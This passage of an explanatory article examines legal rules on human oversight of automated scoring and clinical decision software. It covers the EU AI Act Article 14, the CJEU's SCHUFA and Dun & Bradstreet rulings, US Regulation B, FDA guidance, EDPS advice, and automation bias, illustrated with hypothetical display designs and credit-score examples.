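| **Interpret the output** | She knows the findings but has to combine them | She needs to know what the total and the contributions mean | She needs to know what the 40% measures |
| **Detect a malfunction** | She can spot an odd reading | She can spot an odd reading and see how much it matters | She can spot only an implausible total |
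| **Disregard or override the output** | One finding at a time | One contribution, or the whole result | Only the whole result |

Whether screen C passes depends on what "correctly interpret" means. If the doctor only has to understand what the figure measures, a short label may be enough. If she has to know why this patient got 40%, screen C fails. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could support either reading.

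The duty to detect malfunctions is a stronger argument against showing the 40% without the readings behind it, because the readings could reveal a fault like the broken counting machine. But Article 14 doesn't require every overseer to catch every fault, and the hospital could assign someone else to monitor the laboratory data.

The AI Act requires providers only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, not to show that overseers resist it. A warning at the top of the screen might satisfy a narrow reading of the rule, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions can't prevent the bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can't control how many patients a hospital gives each doctor.

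For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law-enforcement and border uses. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%. If a misleading display led both to make the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 40%, so a second reviewer doesn't remove the need for a good display.

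### When a score is already a decision

Companies that sell scores often argue that they only supply information and the customer makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the elements of the calculation and their weights secret. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

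The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule therefore has three conditions, and the Court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
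- Automated processing must be its only basis. SCHUFA's program produced the score automatically from personal data.
- The effect must be significant. The German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

Producing a credit score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could decline to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't have the information.

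The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and overall agreement with a score would be a poor test. Suppose a bank approves all 900 applicants with sufficient scores and refuses 50 of the 100 with insufficient scores. The bank has followed the score 95% of the time, but an insufficient score led to refusal only half the time. A court following the reasoning in SCHUFA would want to know how the bank treated those 100 applicants.

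The display format doesn't settle the question either. A bank clerk who sees each contribution, as on screen B, may still refuse everyone with a low total. If the agency sent separate findings like those on screen A, the lender would have to combine them, and the judgment doesn't directly cover that arrangement. But a lender that refused nearly everyone with a particular finding, such as a past bankruptcy, would raise a similar problem.

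The judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether German law provided a valid authorisation.

A hospital whose doctors always followed the 30% rule might face a similar argument about its infection aid, although the Court was ruling on credit agencies. Article 22 is also stricter about health data, allowing automated decisions based on it only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case.

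### What the person affected can ask for

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The assessment company later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

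An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't refuse to explain just because its program is complicated. The explanation has to show which personal data the program used and help the person contest the decision.

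None of the three screens would necessarily meet this standard if the company simply printed it out. Screen C doesn't show which data mattered, and screen A shows some data but not how the program combined them. Screen B comes closest, but few applicants would understand "+1.10 in log-odds".

The Court suggested that for profiling like this it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This what-if explanation avoids the misleading halves that Shapley values gave the two drugs. It has a weakness of its own, however. Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and an applicant starts with 70 but loses 15 for a missed payment and 12 for card debt:

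| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 43 | Refused |
| **No missed payment** | 58 | Refused |
| **No card debt** | 55 | Refused |
| **Neither** | 70 | Approved |

If the lender tested only one change at a time, it would find none that altered the result, and the applicant might conclude that neither the payment nor the debt mattered. The lender has to test combinations too. It also has to run the program that made the decision, because an explanation of a simplified copy may not describe how the decision was made.

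A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This procedure protects CK, not the employee who handled her application. An applicant who goes to court might therefore learn more about her score than the employee who relied on it. A company that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes has to use its contract with the vendor to ask for the parts of the score.

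### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles applicants to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit, whether or not a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a scoring system must give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, can't abolish that duty by withdrawing guidance.

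For the applicant with 43 points, a US letter would probably list the missed payment and the card debt as the reasons for refusal. Listing both avoids the mistake of testing one change at a time, but the letter needn't tell her that she would have to fix both to get approved.

A lender that buys only a score can't write this letter without getting reasons from the vendor. The rule makes it hard to use a score that can't be broken down into reasons for the applicant, though the clerk's screen can still show a single number. If the lender's model relies on interactions between factors, writing the letter also raises the problem of dividing their joint effect into separate reasons.

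### Clinical software that a doctor can review

The US rule closest to the choice between screens B and C is in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some medical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they treat a patient.

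Screen C would have trouble meeting this condition because it doesn't show the basis for its output. That wouldn't make screen C illegal, but if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a device, the developer may have to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. So the law accepts either of the grounds for reliance that Holm discusses, an explanation or a tested record, although the FDA can require testing for other reasons too.

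Screen B is a better candidate for the exemption, but a list of contributions doesn't guarantee it. A clinician who sees "+1.10" but can't find out where the number came from has little to review. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked developers to describe in language clinicians can understand the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. It also asked that the software identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the patient, which would help with the faulty white-cell count.

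The FDA also doubts that clinicians can independently review a recommendation when they have to act on it urgently, so an aid for suspected sepsis might not qualify for this exemption however clear its display is. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify at all, so a program that reads photographs of skin lesions is excluded even if it shows concepts a dermatologist can check.

The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still let the clinician review the basis for that recommendation. Software that said only "start antibiotics" would therefore not qualify, even if antibiotics were the only sensible treatment.

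### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, offers more practical advice about displays in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document states that it is not a legal interpretation, so a company can't treat it as a checklist for complying with the AI Act.

The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. It also says interfaces should avoid excessive information without oversimplifying, and give the reviewer enough time to think. Even a colour can encourage someone to accept a result hastily. If the infection aid showed every risk above 30% in bright red, for example, the doctor might treat 31% and 90% as equally urgent.

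The EDPS sees clear advantages in models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions like credit scoring, where reviewers often have no natural baseline for judging a result. It accepts that SHAP, LIME and what-if explanations can help with more complex models, but warns that they can't fully replace an inherently understandable model.

It mainly warns that explanations can create false confidence, especially in unusual cases, where the doctor most needs to notice a problem. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. When the program gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. A company that adds such explanations to help satisfy Article 14 could make its reviewers worse at catching mistakes.

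The EDPS also argues that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. SCHUFA uses similar reasoning to determine who has made a decision, while the EDPS is giving advice about safeguards. As a warning sign, it cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the bank's applicants, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the police exercised their own judgment.

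Reviewers also need permission to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups to determine how much support they got. The rules allowed advisers to override the result, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The way the program presented its results also made them hard to assess. A clearer display might have helped, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so an adviser who spotted a mistake might still have been unable to correct it.
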